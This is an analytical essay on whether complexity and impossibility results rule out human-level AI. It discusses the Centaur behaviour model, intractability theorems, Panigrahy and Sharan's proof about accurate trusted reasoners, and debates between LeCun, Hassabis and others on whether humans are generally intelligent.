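Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The training data had included tasks with two slot machines and with more than three, but no tasks with exactly three and no logical reasoning tasks.

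The logical reasoning result is less impressive than it looks. The questions were based on the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers per question. If the study kept that format, a model that gave every answer the same probability would have scored 20%, slightly more than Centaur. The answer Centaur rated most likely may still have matched people's answers more than 20% of the time, because confident mistakes lower the score sharply.

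Binz and colleagues also had Centaur complete experiments using its own earlier choices as the record, rather than a person's. In the horizon task, players choose between two slot machines for either one round or six. Centaur earned about as much as people did, averaging 54.1 points to their 52.8, and explored the less familiar machine to a similar degree. In a planning task, Centaur repeated rewarded choices in some runs, planned ahead in others and mixed the two in still others, a range also found among people. When predicting moves in economic games, it was right 64% of the time about people but only 35% of the time about an artificial player. People had shown the same pattern in the original study.

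### Predicting choices and making them

A model can predict people well without being able to behave like them. Suppose someone picks slot machine A for 53 rounds, notices that B now pays better, and picks B for the other 47. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice is right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but if the same rule were used to make the choices, it would never switch to B.

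Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur has a similar weakness. In a game where the better machine changed after 50 rounds, Centaur predicted choices more accurately than Llama but adapted less when it played on its own. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. People do switch in such games, but this is only indirect evidence about human-likeness, because the choices Centaur was predicting came from a standard mathematical model of learning.

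Namazova and colleagues' horizon task used human data. People try the less familiar machine more often when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur didn't show this effect, although the task was designed to measure it and was part of Centaur's training. This is hard to reconcile with Binz and colleagues' report of human-like exploration. The two groups' findings may differ partly because they measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and an estimate of how much players valued information, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often players chose the better machine from round to round.

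Centaur also did badly at the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which wasn't in its training data. Players have to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the right one.

When other researchers removed crucial information about the task from its input, Centaur still generally predicted choices better than the specialised models. This suggests that much of its accuracy comes from patterns in participants' earlier behaviour, which it can use without understanding the task.

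Some critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, sees it as a step towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition", and notes that Binz and colleagues toned down their early claim to have built the first truly unified model of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that we should judge such systems by their mechanisms as well as their results. These are good objections if the aim is to explain the mind, but AI-by-Learning concerns only behaviour.

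A more favourable paper, *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), says that models like Centaur can generate choices that are often hard to tell from human ones. It suggests using them to simulate particular kinds of participant, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits, and regularly checking the results against new human data. Those checks would also need to cover more kinds of people. Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that most of the original participants were educated people from industrialised Western countries, and that the team plans to quadruple the training data to include a broader range.

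### What beating chance shows

Centaur shows that a practical learner can predict human behaviour better than chance in many laboratory tasks. This doesn't contradict the Ingenia theorem, which allows any number of easy distributions. The result is weak evidence about the rest of human life, since participants mostly chose from a short list of options in tasks that fit into text. Centaur also started from Llama, which had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

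Ingenia's standard also fits this kind of data badly. A person might choose either of two slot machines, so both choices count as human and a coin toss would always pass. Centaur is good at estimating how likely each choice is, which AI-by-Learning does not measure. The standard also covers only situations drawn from D. When Centaur plays on its own, its choices can lead to situations that people rarely get into, so a program could meet Ingenia's standard and still fail the tests that Namazova and colleagues set.

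Success at a few tasks might even be enough to meet the standard for human behaviour as a whole. In the earlier example, four of the 1,024 possible behaviours were human, and a program had to succeed 0.40% of the time. A program that gives a human response half the time in 1% of situations, and guesses at random in the rest, would succeed about 0.89% of the time, more than twice the required rate.

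Van Rooij and Guest accept that AI may mimic people on some tasks. If those tasks make up even a small, fixed share of what people do, it is hard to see why existing systems must fall short of Ingenia's standard, as van Rooij and colleagues say they do. A system that met the standard this way would be nothing like a person. The low standard makes the theorem mathematically stronger but less relevant to whether anyone can build a convincing imitation of a human being.

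### A process that did produce human minds

Whatever we conclude about learning from data, a physical process, evolution, produced people. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) uses this against anyone who thinks that humans are physical systems but that no physical process can tractably produce human-level language. He argues that either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. We can't rule out such an event, since nobody would be around to ask about it on planets where it didn't happen. But Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck, so he thinks that assuming P ≠ NP in this debate may beg the question.

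I think evolution could have produced minds without P = NP or extraordinary luck. Producing minds might be intractable in general even though the particular case evolution faced was manageable, just as some satisfiability problems are easy. Guerzhoy makes the same distinction when he criticises van Rooij and colleagues. His dilemma works only against someone who thinks the case on Earth was itself infeasible.

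Blind luck seems an unlikely explanation. By a rough estimate, 10⁴⁰ cells have lived on Earth. If each had been a separate random guess, evolution could have tried every string of about 133 bits, but the human genome contains about six billion bits. Even if much of the genome doesn't matter, evolution must still have relied on regularities, such as the way small improvements can build on one another.

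Evolution also differed from Ingenia's task. It had no examples of human behaviour to copy, it favoured whatever survived and reproduced, and it took billions of years. Its success is therefore evidence against the broad claim that creating human-like minds is infeasible, but weaker evidence about whether engineers can do it by training a program on human data.

*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) argues that appealing to evolution only moves the difficulty elsewhere. Patricia Rich, Ronald de Haan and Iris van Rooij worked on both this paper and the later Ingenia theorem.

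They start from the premise that always choosing the action with the best expected outcome is intractable. Several theories of the mind avoid this problem by proposing that people use quicker methods. In one theory, we have a toolbox of simple rules of thumb; in another, the mind consists entirely of specialised modules; in a third, we trade accuracy against mental effort. According to all three, evolution finds the rules, modules or shortcuts that work well.

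Rich and colleagues asked how hard that job is. Their model has a set of situations, a set of possible actions and a measure of how good each action is in each situation. Evolution has to find a mind of the required type whose actions are good enough on average. They proved that this is NP-hard for all three theories by translating a known hard problem into it. That problem is to choose trios of people from a list so that everyone is in exactly one chosen trio.

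Of the minds that Rich and colleagues considered, only the one that always looks for the best action is easy to evolve. It needs just one short procedure, which goes through all the options and picks the best. But that procedure takes far too long to be usable, and the minds that run quickly are hard to evolve.

One objection is that evolution is random and has no goal. Rich and colleagues reply that they treat it as a random process of mutation, reproduction and selection, and that random searches face the same limits on what they can do in a reasonable time.

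The more serious problem is that their result has the same gap as the Ingenia theorem. It rules out a method that works for every possible combination of situations and rewards, but evolution only had to produce behaviour that works for those on Earth. Rich and colleagues come close to saying this. Since people exist and act sensibly, they suggest that the world must be "friendly", in that it tends to present tasks that can be solved. They offer this as a direction for research, not as an explanation. But if evolution got around a worst-case result because the world is friendly, engineers might be able to do the same. Ruling that out would take a proof about the world people live in.

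## How do the conclusions change when the target is human performance?

The best-established impossibility results about AI show that no program can be optimal in every computable environment, and that no fast learner can handle every distribution that a fast program could generate. We have no reason to think that people can do either. There are far fewer proofs that AI can't match human performance.

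| Target | What the proofs establish | Do people meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal in all computable environments | No program is, though some come as close as we like | No, if a computer could simulate a brain |
| Able to learn any efficiently computable function | No fast learner is, under widely held assumptions | No, if human learning is tractable |
| Human-like in behaviour | Nothing | Yes, by definition |
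| Human-level on most tasks | Nothing | About half, if the standard is the median |
| At least as good as any person on every single question | No system is, if it never errs and people trust it | No individual does |

The last target is much harder to meet than the two above. A machine could outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything and still miss it by failing one puzzle that a schoolchild can solve. Guerzhoy points out that a proof about human-like behaviour would need an exact definition of "human-like", which nobody has. The lack of such proofs therefore doesn't mean that human-like behaviour is easy to achieve.

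### How much depends on P ≠ NP?

The result about learning any efficient function depends on an unproved assumption about NP. If P = NP and someone found a practical method that exploited this, a learner could quickly find the shortest fast program that fits its examples, and could therefore learn from a realistic number of them. The results about optimality and about matching people on every question would still hold. Their proofs use programs that refer to themselves, as the halting problem proof does, so faster methods for NP problems don't affect them.

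Nobody has settled whether P = NP, but OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports. The hypothesis held that any method for 3-SAT, a version of satisfiability in which each condition involves three values, takes exponential time in the worst case. The new method is faster than exponential, though still not polynomial. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) already calls the hypothesis "now-defunct".

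NP-hardness therefore gives less reason than it once did to expect fully exponential growth, but the practical difference may be small. A method that takes 2 to the power √n steps is subexponential, yet for n = 10,000 it would still need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far too many for any computer.

In November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved that VP ≠ VNP, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). This is the arithmetic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and it means that some easily defined expressions can't be calculated efficiently. It doesn't imply that P ≠ NP, but the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson said he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

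### The tractable cognition thesis

Guerzhoy sorts the arguments against language models by whether they imply that human-level language is uncomputable, intractable, or only infeasible to learn from data. People are a good counterexample to the claim that something people do is intractable, at least if brains are physical systems with limited time. They are a weaker counterexample to claims about learning, because children don't start learning from nothing.

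Cognitive scientists generally assume that human mental abilities must be tractable, a view called the tractable cognition thesis. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) explains that people have limited resources and respond in a realistic amount of time, so a process that would take millions of years can't explain their abilities. Laboratory experiments can hide this problem because they use small tasks. A theory might explain how someone plans four errands, but if the number of steps it requires doubles with each added errand, it can't explain how the same person plans a month of errands.

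If the thesis is right, a definition of general intelligence that requires solving an intractable problem excludes people. A proof that no machine can meet the definition might be correct, but it wouldn't show a difference between machines and people.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem, which is intractable in general. The problem is to work out which beliefs still hold after something changes. For example, if someone carries a blue cup of tea into the kitchen, the cup is still blue, but the tea is now in the kitchen too. But as Guerzhoy points out, Fodor doesn't claim that people always solve the problem exactly. A machine that sometimes failed to update the tea's location could therefore still be human-level.

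In its strictest form, the thesis limits human abilities to what a polynomial-time method can do. Van Rooij has argued that this is too strict, because a problem can be NP-hard in general but easy for inputs with a certain structure. The alternative is to allow fixed-parameter tractable problems, where any faster-than-polynomial growth in running time depends only on some feature of the input, k. For any fixed k, the time grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's size. People could then be able to solve such problems as long as k is usually small.

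Van de Pol and colleagues used these ideas to study how people reason about one another's beliefs, as in "Ayla thinks that Murat believes in unicorns". They proved that their mathematical model of this reasoning is intractable. The problem remains intractable even with a limit on how deeply beliefs can be nested, as in "you believe that I believe that you believe something". Since people do reason about beliefs, a result like this suggests that a model may be too general and cover cases that nobody could handle.

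The thesis is an assumption about minds rather than a theorem, and it applies only to using an ability. It doesn't refute the Ingenia theorem, because a program that runs quickly can still be infeasible to find.

### Planning a route

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. It is NP-hard, and checking every route is impractical even for short lists. Twenty cities allow about 60 quadrillion routes, which would take nearly two years to check at a billion per second.

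But if the cities lie on a circle, the shortest route just goes around it. Van de Pol and colleagues use a less regular layout to explain fixed-parameter tractability. A rubber band stretched around all the cities on a map would touch some and enclose the rest, and the enclosed cities make the problem hard. If there are k enclosed cities and n cities in total, one known method takes roughly 2ᵏ × k² × n steps. For 1,000 cities with five enclosed, that is 800,000 steps, which a computer running a billion steps per second would finish in a fraction of a second. With 50 enclosed, the same computer would need about 90,000 years.

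Computers can also solve many large problems that lack such a convenient structure. The essayist Gwern reports in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that they have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. We can know this without knowing the shortest route, because other methods calculate a length that no route can be shorter than.

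This is consistent with the travelling salesman problem being NP-hard, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. People can't find the shortest route for every possible set of cities either. Suppose an experienced dispatcher plans delivery rounds that are 5% longer than necessary. A program whose rounds are at most 1% longer than necessary is better than the dispatcher, even though it hasn't solved the problem in the mathematical sense.

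The structure of ordinary maps also helps, because going directly from one place to another is never longer than going through a third. A tractable method can therefore guarantee a route at most one and a half times as long as the shortest, and it usually does better. If the distances between cities could be any numbers, even guaranteeing a route within a fixed multiple of the shortest would be NP-hard.

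### Does complexity keep AI close to the human level?

Gwern was replying to writers such as Ramez Naam, who argued from complexity that AI won't get far ahead of people. The argument is that most important tasks are NP-hard or harder, so any agent can solve only small versions of them. The best agent could then solve only slightly larger versions than its rivals, and would gain little from the difference. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't rule out human-level AI.

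Gwern thinks nearly every step of the argument is doubtful. Approximate answers are often good enough, and typical cases are often much easier than the worst ones. People can also change the task. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can follow lines and barcodes on the floor. An AI could also use far more hardware than a human brain contains.

Extra speed helps less than Gwern suggests when the only available method takes 2ⁿ steps. A computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. But small advantages can matter a great deal in competition. By Gwern's calculation, the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, enough to win 99.8% of five-game matches.

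Nathan Myhrvold, another writer whom Gwern criticises, expected people to keep doing hard mathematics, at least for the time being. Gwern replies that Go is also extremely hard in the worst case, yet programs play it far better than any human. Myhrvold's example has become much less convincing since AI proved VP ≠ VNP, a theorem about what computers can't do efficiently.

Aaronson makes the same point about machines that might defeat humanity. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" through evolution, not the ability to solve every NP problem quickly.

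Gwern concludes that we can learn little from complexity classes about what people or AI can do. This is a bit too strong, because some tasks leave no room for approximation. A thief who has 99% of the digits of a secret key right still can't read the message, so the difficulty of finding the exact key matters a great deal. But people can't work out such keys in their heads, so a machine doesn't need this ability to be human-level.

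### Is a human-level design too hard to find?

Gwern's replies are mostly about the tasks an AI would have to do. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, instead asks in *Computation complexity of AGI design* how hard it would be to find a design for AGI from scratch. Kosoy grants that people are generally intelligent and presumably can't solve NP-complete problems at will. But Kosoy conjectures that finding the highest-scoring program of a given length, on a measure of intelligence like Legg and Hutter's, takes time exponential in that length.

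Kosoy doesn't prove this, but gives several reasons to suspect it. One is that AGI would be a "magic wand" we could use on any problem, and mathematics often rules out methods that powerful. Another comes from Solomonoff induction, the ideal form of prediction behind AIXI. It considers every program that could have produced the data. Limiting it to programs that run for at most T steps makes it computable, but the calculation takes about T × 2ᵀ steps. For T = 50, this is nearly two years at a billion steps per second. A machine that could solve NP-complete problems instantly would make the calculation feasible, which suggests a connection with NP. But since the exponential time hypothesis was disproved, the comparison with NP-complete problems has given less support to the word "exponentially".

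Kosoy acknowledges that we don't need the best program of a given length, but expects good ones to be hard to find too. A reader replied that an NP-complete problem can be easy except at extremely large sizes. Kosoy agreed and accepted that human-level AI might be feasible with practical resources even if the conjecture is true.

This concession matters because the human level is a fixed point, whereas the conjecture is about how difficulty grows with intelligence. Suppose that each extra point on some scale of intelligence doubles the number of steps needed to find a design. Nobody would ever reach 1,000 points. Whether a search could reach the human level depends on where people fall on the scale, which the conjecture doesn't establish. If they score 30, a search might take about a billion steps, which a computer can do in a second, but if they score 200, the search is infeasible.

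Kosoy suggests that evolution produced people through extraordinary luck. If so, engineers would have to study the brain and copy the part that was hard to find. But nobody reverse-engineered the brain to build the language models that Chen and colleagues consider human-level. If they are right, this is evidence against Kosoy's prediction. Kosoy could reply that these models didn't start from scratch, because they learned from an enormous amount of text written by people, whose brains already had that part.

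### Matching people on every question

A proof by Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, does use people as the standard. It concerns systems that may either answer a question or say "don't know", and it uses three definitions:

- **Accurate:** the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain as often as it likes.
- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
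- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a person has a provably correct answer, the system has some chance, however small, of giving that answer too.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties. Each is easy to achieve on its own. A program that always says "don't know" is accurate, and we can safely trust it. A program that answers every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin counts as a human-level reasoner, because it has a 50% chance of giving the answer that a person has proved.

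The questions in the main version of the proof are about computer programs. A program is "well-behaved" if it eventually halts on every input. Let A be an AI system that examines programs and answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know".

Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that uses A's own verdicts, and name it after the logician Kurt Gödel. We can call it G. Its input is a program P and a log that is supposed to record, step by step, how A examined P. G works roughly as follows:

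1. Check that the log is a possible record of A examining P. If it isn't, halt.
2. Check whether the log ends with the verdict that P is well-behaved. If it doesn't, halt.
3. Otherwise, run P on this same input, wait for its output and return something different.

**If A is accurate, G is well-behaved.** Checking a log takes finite time. G runs P only if A has classified P as well-behaved. If A is accurate, P will then halt on any input, so G always halts.

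**If A is accurate, it can never classify G as well-behaved.** Suppose it did, and let L be the log of that verdict. When G receives its own text and L as input, the log is genuine and ends with "well-behaved", so G runs itself on the same input, and this repeats forever. G therefore never halts on this input, so A's verdict was wrong.

A can't output "not well-behaved" for G either, because that would also be wrong, so it has to output "don't know". But anyone who trusts A can assume it is accurate and use the first of these lemmas to prove that G is well-behaved. This proof is short, and A can never output its conclusion, so A isn't a human-level reasoner.

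The person's proof that G is well-behaved depends on trusting that A is accurate. Without that trust, they have shown only that G is well-behaved if A is accurate, which a machine could also prove.

Suppose A searches for proofs from the standard axioms of mathematics and answers only when it finds one. Someone who believes that these axioms never lead to a false conclusion can use that belief to show that G is well-behaved. If we added the belief to A's axioms, the improved system could solve the old puzzle, but it would face a new version of G, built from its own logs. Panigrahy and Sharan say that the same would happen if developers trained a new version of A to solve the puzzle.

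### Every question and no errors

The result holds only if a human-level reasoner must match people on every question they ask. If it had to match them on only 99.9% of those questions, A could say "don't know" about G and still qualify. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result describes the worst case and that a system with this limitation could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems might encounter self-referential questions in practice.

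It also depends on ruling out errors. A system that called G well-behaved would be wrong, because G would run forever on one peculiar input, but the system could still be right about every program that anyone uses.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a version that allows some errors. It replaces accuracy with a form of calibration, which requires the probability that the system outputs "halts" to be within 0.25 of the probability that the program halts. The system may therefore output "halts" up to a quarter of the time for a program that never halts. Even so, if the system always halts, there is a program that halts with a probability of at least 99% but for which the system always outputs "don't know".

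This kind of calibration is much stricter than the ordinary kind because Panigrahy and Sharan require the limit of 0.25 to hold for each program separately. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance, even if the forecast for one of those days was a bad mistake. A system judged by its average record could likewise be badly wrong about one self-referring program and remain well calibrated.

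Another version of the result covers halting within a time limit. Suppose a program runs A to predict whether the program itself will halt within, say, a billion steps. The program halts as soon as A answers "no", and otherwise runs forever. If A quickly answered "no", the program would halt in time and A would be wrong. An accurate A must therefore either run for almost the full billion steps or answer "don't know". A person who trusts A can see immediately that the program won't halt in time.

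Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, finding a path through a network, and checking whether a program will do something harmful. They show that an accurate and trusted safety checker would also have to abstain on some programs that people can prove harmless or harmful.

### Would an accurate, trusted person do any better?

The proof assumes only that A is a program, so if a computer could simulate human reasoning, we could use the same construction on a person. Suppose Alice checks programs and never makes a mistake, and her colleague Bob trusts her. We could in principle build a version of G that uses logs of Alice's brain activity. Bob could then prove that this program is well-behaved, but Alice couldn't say so without being wrong. Alice therefore isn't a human-level reasoner by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition.

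The sentence "Alice will never say that this sentence is true" is a simpler puzzle that works in a similar way. If Alice says it is true, it becomes false. If she never makes a mistake, she will never say it, so the sentence is true and Bob can say so. This doesn't make Bob more intelligent than Alice, because she could say that the same sentence about Bob is true when he can't.

The theorem doesn't apply to real people, because they make mistakes, but it doesn't apply to machines that make mistakes either. It would separate people from machines only if people could be perfectly accurate and had some ability that no program could reproduce. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim this, and they say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

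The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in 1989, argued that human mathematical insight goes beyond what any Turing machine can do. They relied on Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They claimed that people can see that such a statement is true.

The usual objection is that we can see this only if we know that the system is consistent. If the system describes our own reasoning, we would have to be certain that our reasoning is sound, and we aren't. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this problem by making trust an explicit assumption and having the person in their proof trust a system other than their own reasoning. Their conclusion is therefore narrower and covers only AI systems that are accurate and trusted.

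If Lucas and Penrose were right, no computer could be fully human-like, and van Rooij and colleagues would be wrong to grant that a suitable program exists. The effect on human-level performance at most tasks is less clear, since few tasks require anyone to recognise that a Gödel statement is true. The proof of VP ≠ VNP shows that a machine can do mathematics that people had failed to do for 47 years, whether or not it has the special insight Lucas and Penrose had in mind. It doesn't refute them, because they were concerned with what is possible in principle.

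### Does a machine need a perfect model of the brain?

Landgrebe and Smith set a stricter standard still in their 2023 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Engineers can achieve human-level intelligence only by emulating the human neurocognitive system in software.
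3. To do this, they need a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
4. Such a model of a complex system is mathematically impossible.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith haven't established the fourth step. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof about complex systems. They mostly argue that known kinds of mathematics can't model the brain. They say that developing a new kind that could would take a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought this impossible. Rapaport objects that our distant ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

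The second step is at least as doubtful. Rapaport distinguishes simulating a behaviour, which means producing the same results by any method, from emulating it, which means producing them in the same way. He thinks simulating intelligence somewhere within the human range would be enough for AGI. He compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to the claim that we can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. Rockets get there by a different method, and Stockfish similarly beats every human player at chess without a model of anyone's brain.

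Landgrebe and Smith also demand more reliability than people have. They say a self-driving car needs the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport replies that human drivers aren't perfect, so it should be enough for the car to have fewer serious accidents than they do. Landgrebe and Smith point out that a machine with an inadequate model of language might respond to a cry for help with a routine question, or miss a pun, but people also do both.

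Rapaport goes further and suggests that imperfect models may be necessary. Any model leaves something out, and someone who tried to account for everything would be too overwhelmed to act. This fits Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as coping with insufficient knowledge and resources, which Rapaport quotes with approval.

Landgrebe and Smith's best reason for requiring perfection is that small errors in a model of a complex system grow exponentially. Rapaport takes this to be a claim about NP, but exponential growth in errors is different from exponential growth in computing time. Errors also grow this way in weather models, which can't predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day three months from now but can still generate weather that would be normal for London.

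A model of a particular person might likewise soon stop matching what that person does, yet still do things that a person might do. That would be enough to make it human-like. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the model's errors might instead accumulate until its behavior made no sense. This is possible, but it doesn't follow from the brain being a complex system, and we would have to build and test such models to find out.

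## Are humans themselves generally intelligent?

The best-established limits on AI probably apply to people as well. If general intelligence requires the best possible results in every computable environment, or the ability to learn every pattern a fast program might produce, people probably don't have it.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued in December 2025 that humans don't have general intelligence. He said on The Information Bottleneck podcast (*EP20*) that people are specialised and only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had already defended two other positions.

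| Writer | What "general" means | Are people general? |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Able to solve every kind of problem efficiently | No, and nothing could be |
| Hassabis | Able to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data | Yes, approximately |
| Deutsch | Able to explain anything that has an explanation | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | Able to learn a very wide variety of things | Yes, to a much greater degree than chimpanzees |

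### Why people might only seem general

LeCun argues in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that human intelligence consists of abilities that evolved because they helped us survive. A $30 gadget can beat almost anyone at chess. People once had careers filling in tables of logarithms, which computers now do far better. Science fiction writers used to imagine testing a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral, which turned out to be fairly easy for a machine.

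LeCun thinks humans struggle with chess mainly because of limited memory. With 30 legal moves in each position, the next four moves can go 810,000 ways, and nobody can keep track of them all. Meanwhile, robots still can't do what any cat can do. This pattern, in which tasks that are easy for humans are hard for computers and vice versa, is called Moravec's paradox. It makes sense if what we find easy reflects what our ancestors needed to do.

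LeCun also explains why we might not notice how specialised we are. We can describe a container of gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, which are related by a simple equation. But even a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and speed. We ignore nearly all of this information and call it heat or entropy. In a 2019 interview, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, he suggested the molecules' movements might have a strong structure that we aren't wired to perceive, in which case we would be general only across the things we can imagine.

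This explanation is possible, but people do know about many of their limits. LeCun's own examples are tasks we can describe but do badly. The post *Are Human Brains Universal?* similarly argues that being able to describe a problem doesn't mean being able to solve it, so we shouldn't expect problems beyond us to be unimaginable.

### Counting what a brain could store

LeCun also answered Hassabis with a calculation comparing the number of possible visual tasks with the number a brain could do. The optic nerve from one eye has about a million fibres, and the calculation assumes that each is either on or off at any moment. A visual task then consists of answering yes or no to each pattern of signals, such as whether it contains a face.

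With three fibres there are 2³ = 8 patterns. A task assigns yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tasks. A device with five bits of memory has only 32 states, so it can be set up to do at most 32 of these tasks. A fourth fibre raises the number of tasks to 65,536, and the same device can then do at most one in 2,048.

With a million fibres, the number of patterns is 2^1,000,000, which has 301,030 digits, and the number of tasks is 2^(2^1,000,000). LeCun assumes the brain has 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), a number also given in Stanford's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence*. He also assumes 32 bits per synapse, or 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits in total, so the brain can do at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) of the tasks, a tiny fraction. LeCun concludes that we are ridiculously specialised.

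The arithmetic is right, and the exact amount of storage hardly matters. A brain with 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits could store an arbitrary task on up to 51 fibres, because such a task takes one bit for each of 2⁵¹ patterns. A thousand times as much storage would raise the limit to 61 fibres.

However, the same calculation applies to every finite machine. A computer that used every atom in the observable universe to store one bit would have about 10⁸⁰ bits. It could store an arbitrary yes-or-no task on black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, but not on images of 17 by 17. By this standard a thermostat, a person and any future AI are all ridiculously specialised. LeCun accepts this, because he thinks there can never be a completely general intelligence. But it means we can't learn anything about people in particular from the calculation.

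Nearly all the tasks it counts also have no regularity to learn. The only way to do one of them is to have the full list of answers, which is 2^1,000,000 bits long. Someone whose eye received 30 patterns a second for 80 years would see about 75 billion. Even if a teacher gave them the right answer for every one, they would still have only a 50% chance of getting the next new pattern right. No amount of intelligence would help, so it seems odd to treat failure here as a lack of intelligence.

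If we count only tasks with a short description, there are far fewer to learn. Fewer than 2^1,001 tasks have a program of 1,000 bits or less, which is far below the limit of 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵), so the calculation doesn't rule out that a brain could learn any one of them. It might still fail to find the right program, but that would be a limit on learning rather than storage.

### The scrambled optic nerve

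LeCun's other example from 2019 is more informative because it does involve a pattern. Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and inserted a device that connected its million fibres to the brain in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but signals from neighbouring points in a scene would end up far apart in the visual cortex. LeCun predicts that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because neurons there mostly connect to others nearby.

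A computer could store the new order in about 18.5 million bits, less than many phone photographs. It could also work out much of that order from experience, because neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, so their fibres would tend to be on at the same time. A different kind of learner could therefore succeed at this task, and if a person couldn't, their inductive bias would be the reason.

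Neural networks show the same trade-off. In a fully connected network, every input goes to every unit in the first layer, so shuffling the pixels of all its training images in the same way doesn't affect how well it learns. A convolutional network, the kind LeCun pioneered, is designed on the assumption that nearby pixels are related. It usually learns from ordinary photographs much better than a fully connected network, but it loses this advantage when the pixels are shuffled. If the visual cortex works in a similar way, it trades some generality for better performance on the images that people actually see.

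LeCun called his argument "quasi-mathematical", but his claim about the child is a prediction about biology. A baby's brain might rewire itself more than he expects, and we can't determine how much by counting functions.

### Can a brain learn anything computable?

Hassabis agrees that, because of the no-free-lunch theorems, any finite system has to specialise to some extent around the target distribution it is learning. But he considers a system general if its design would in principle let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and AI foundation models both come close to being Turing machines.

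If a computer could simulate a person, that person would not be general in the strict sense of being able to learn every computable pattern. Suppose the person sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and tries to predict each next digit. A program could run the simulation on the digits so far and then add the opposite of whatever it predicts. If the simulation predicts 0, the next digit is 1. The sequence is computable because a program generates it, but the person would be wrong every time, however much of it they saw. The same argument applies to any learner that a computer could simulate.

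Hassabis could fix this by limiting how long the rule behind the data takes to run. For any such limit, a learner can try the programs that stay within it, shortest first, and discard each one that makes a wrong prediction. The learner will eventually stop making mistakes. A person with unlimited time and paper could do the same. But if the right program is 100 bits long, there may be about 2¹⁰⁰ programs to go through, which is too many in practice.

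Being approximately a Turing machine is also a weak qualification for general intelligence, because some very simple systems that nobody would call intelligent are Turing-complete. A system is Turing-complete if it could carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. Gwern's *‘computability’ directory* lists a 2023 proof by Hull and Zakharevich that flat origami is Turing-complete. The way a pleat folds can represent a 0 or a 1, and the creases where pleats meet can act as logic gates.

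Carrying out a procedure is also different from learning a task. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess could work through Stockfish's program with a pencil and might eventually play a brilliant move without having learned the game. At one step per second, they would need about 95 years to do the calculation that a processor running at three billion steps per second does in one second.

Hassabis's appeal to history is more convincing. He finds it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Chess may be weak evidence, because its inventors designed it for people, with a small board and short rules. Aircraft are better evidence, because how air flows over a wing doesn't depend on what people find easy. But no individual could design and build a 747 alone, so it is stronger evidence of what people can do together, over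 generations, than of what one brain can learn.

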